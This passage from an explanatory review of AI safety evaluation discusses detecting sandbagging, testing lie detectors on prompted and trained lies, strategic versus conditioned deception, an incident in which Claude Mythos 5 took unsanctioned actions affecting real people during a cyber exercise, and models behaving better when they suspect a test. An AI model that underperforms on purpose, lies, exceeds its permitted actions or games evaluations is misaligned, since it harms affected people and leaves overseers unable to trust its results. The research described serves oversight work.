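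The test also misses most faking. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking. A model that knows 90 of 100 answers can pass for a mediocre one by getting 50 right, which is far above chance.

Cacioli tried the test on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, all small models well behind the frontier. Cacioli prompted them to underperform deliberately on 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10 percent. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent.

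Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction, and gave the same answer as before on 61 to 89 percent of questions, depending on the subject. Llama did score lower, but mainly because it chose option E or F 58 percent of the time, wherever the right answer was.

When instructed instead to pick the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen scored between 2.4 and 12.0 percent and Phi between 3.0 and 8.4 percent. Both models could evidently avoid right answers, but the instruction to underperform didn't make them do so. A below-chance score also needn't involve deceit, since the models were openly following the prompt here.

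The content of options E and F was not the main reason Llama favored them. The original questions listed the options in a fixed order, which left that explanation open, but Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) tested it by rotating the options. Llama chose E on 51.2 percent of questions before the rotation and 49.9 percent after it. It often changed its letter on individual questions, however, so the preference was only a tendency.

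After the rotation, Llama was right on 72.1 percent of questions when the answer was at E and 4.3 percent when it was at A, which is clearly below chance (95 percent interval 1.6 to 7.1 percent). Someone who looked only at the questions with the answer at A might have concluded that Llama was avoiding right answers. Spreading the right answers evenly over the positions prevents this mistake.

Cacioli also sampled five answers per question at temperature 0.7. Agreement averaged 47.4 percent, not far above the roughly 36 percent expected from five random guesses among ten options. Deliberate underperformance, at least when a prompt requests it, can therefore look much like ignorance. Llama's accuracy fell from 38.0 percent under normal instructions to 21.7 percent when it was told to underperform, so it was missing some questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

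Cacioli proposes that a sudden preference for certain answer positions could serve as a warning. The evidence comes from one model that obeyed an explicit instruction, and nobody has measured how often other unusual prompts cause the same shift. A more capable model could avoid the shift by choosing plausible wrong answers in every position.

### Knowing what a model believes

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. To test a lie detector, researchers need known lies, so they must first establish what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. The study can therefore include only lies that some existing method can expose, and its results may not apply to other lies.

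To study lies requested by a prompt, the researchers chose questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then told the model to lie. They took the correct answers as evidence of the model's beliefs. Across 31 open-weight models, detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones.

The 13 models trained to hide something were a harder test. The researchers built them from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also looked for some of the beliefs in new situations. One model denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly, but revealed its assumption by choosing feminine forms when it translated a user's first-person account of a trip to a bakery into French. Repeating the direct question would mostly have produced the same denial.

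The table gives each detector's median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest statements it does not flag. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Internal states when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Token probabilities on unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

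A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates the detector's ability, because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed what the model believed. It is little evidence of how well the detector would work on a model that doesn't write its beliefs down.

A lie detector's accuracy also depends on the kind of lie it was trained on. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Its AUROC was 0.84 when the model was trying to convince someone of a false claim about itself, but 0.13 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge, which means the classifier usually rated honest answers as more suspect than lies. Classifiers trained on examples of the same kind of lie did far better, so the internal states contain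 relevant information. The difficulty is finding a signal that also works for kinds of lies that have no labeled examples.

Even a reliable detector of false statements wouldn't show that a model intended to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term *strategic deception* for systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They contrast it with conditioned deception, as when a dog whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. The owner may wrongly conclude that the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may have no idea what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply be responding to the name.

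Two other explanations make it harder to label a response as deliberate misbehavior. A model that lies in a fictional scenario may be playing a role that the prompt seems to invite. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere.

Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation to distinguish among these explanations. If the model is trying to make someone believe something, its behavior should depend on what that person already believes and on what the model stands to gain. A conditioned response should depend mainly on the cue. Resampling from the original prompt can't provide this evidence because it keeps the person, the incentive and the cue the same. Agent oversight protocols that rely on resampling have the same limit.

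The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The estimated probability of eliciting such actions is therefore 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 11 to 35 percent. This rate alone does not show whether the actions were deliberate, because it could come from a model that sometimes misunderstood the limits of the exercise or from one that sometimes chose to ignore them.

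*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model in simulated versions of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. This alone would suggest a mistake, but the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Those answers weaken the case for an innocent misunderstanding, although they may not reflect what guided the model's actions during the task. The paper recommends treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

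### When a model recognizes the test

A model may behave differently when it classifies its input as a test. Repeated tests can then give highly consistent results that are a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

This possibility has become harder to dismiss. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model can consider this without acting on it, so the figure doesn't show how much the test results were distorted.

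The potential distortion is easy to calculate. If a model suspects a test in a share s of runs, its overall rate of misbehavior is

rate = s × r(suspects a test) + (1 − s) × r(doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and 5 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the measured rate of misbehavior is about 0.3 percent. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of ordinary runs, it misbehaves in about 4.5 percent of them, fifteen times as often. A million test runs would estimate the 0.3 percent very precisely but would not measure the rate in ordinary use.

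To detect this kind of dependence, a tester has to vary the cues and compare the rates. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with an environment that tempts models to cheat on a task. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment.

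The drop shows that Fable 5.2's behavior depended on the cue, but not why. The model may have cheated less to look good, or it may have read the cue as a sign that cheating was unwelcome. Training may also have taught it to behave carefully whenever a prompt mentions a benchmark, much as another model might respond to the name Alice.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for the influence of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readings connected this awareness to a specific choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the audit's misbehavior rates for test awareness.
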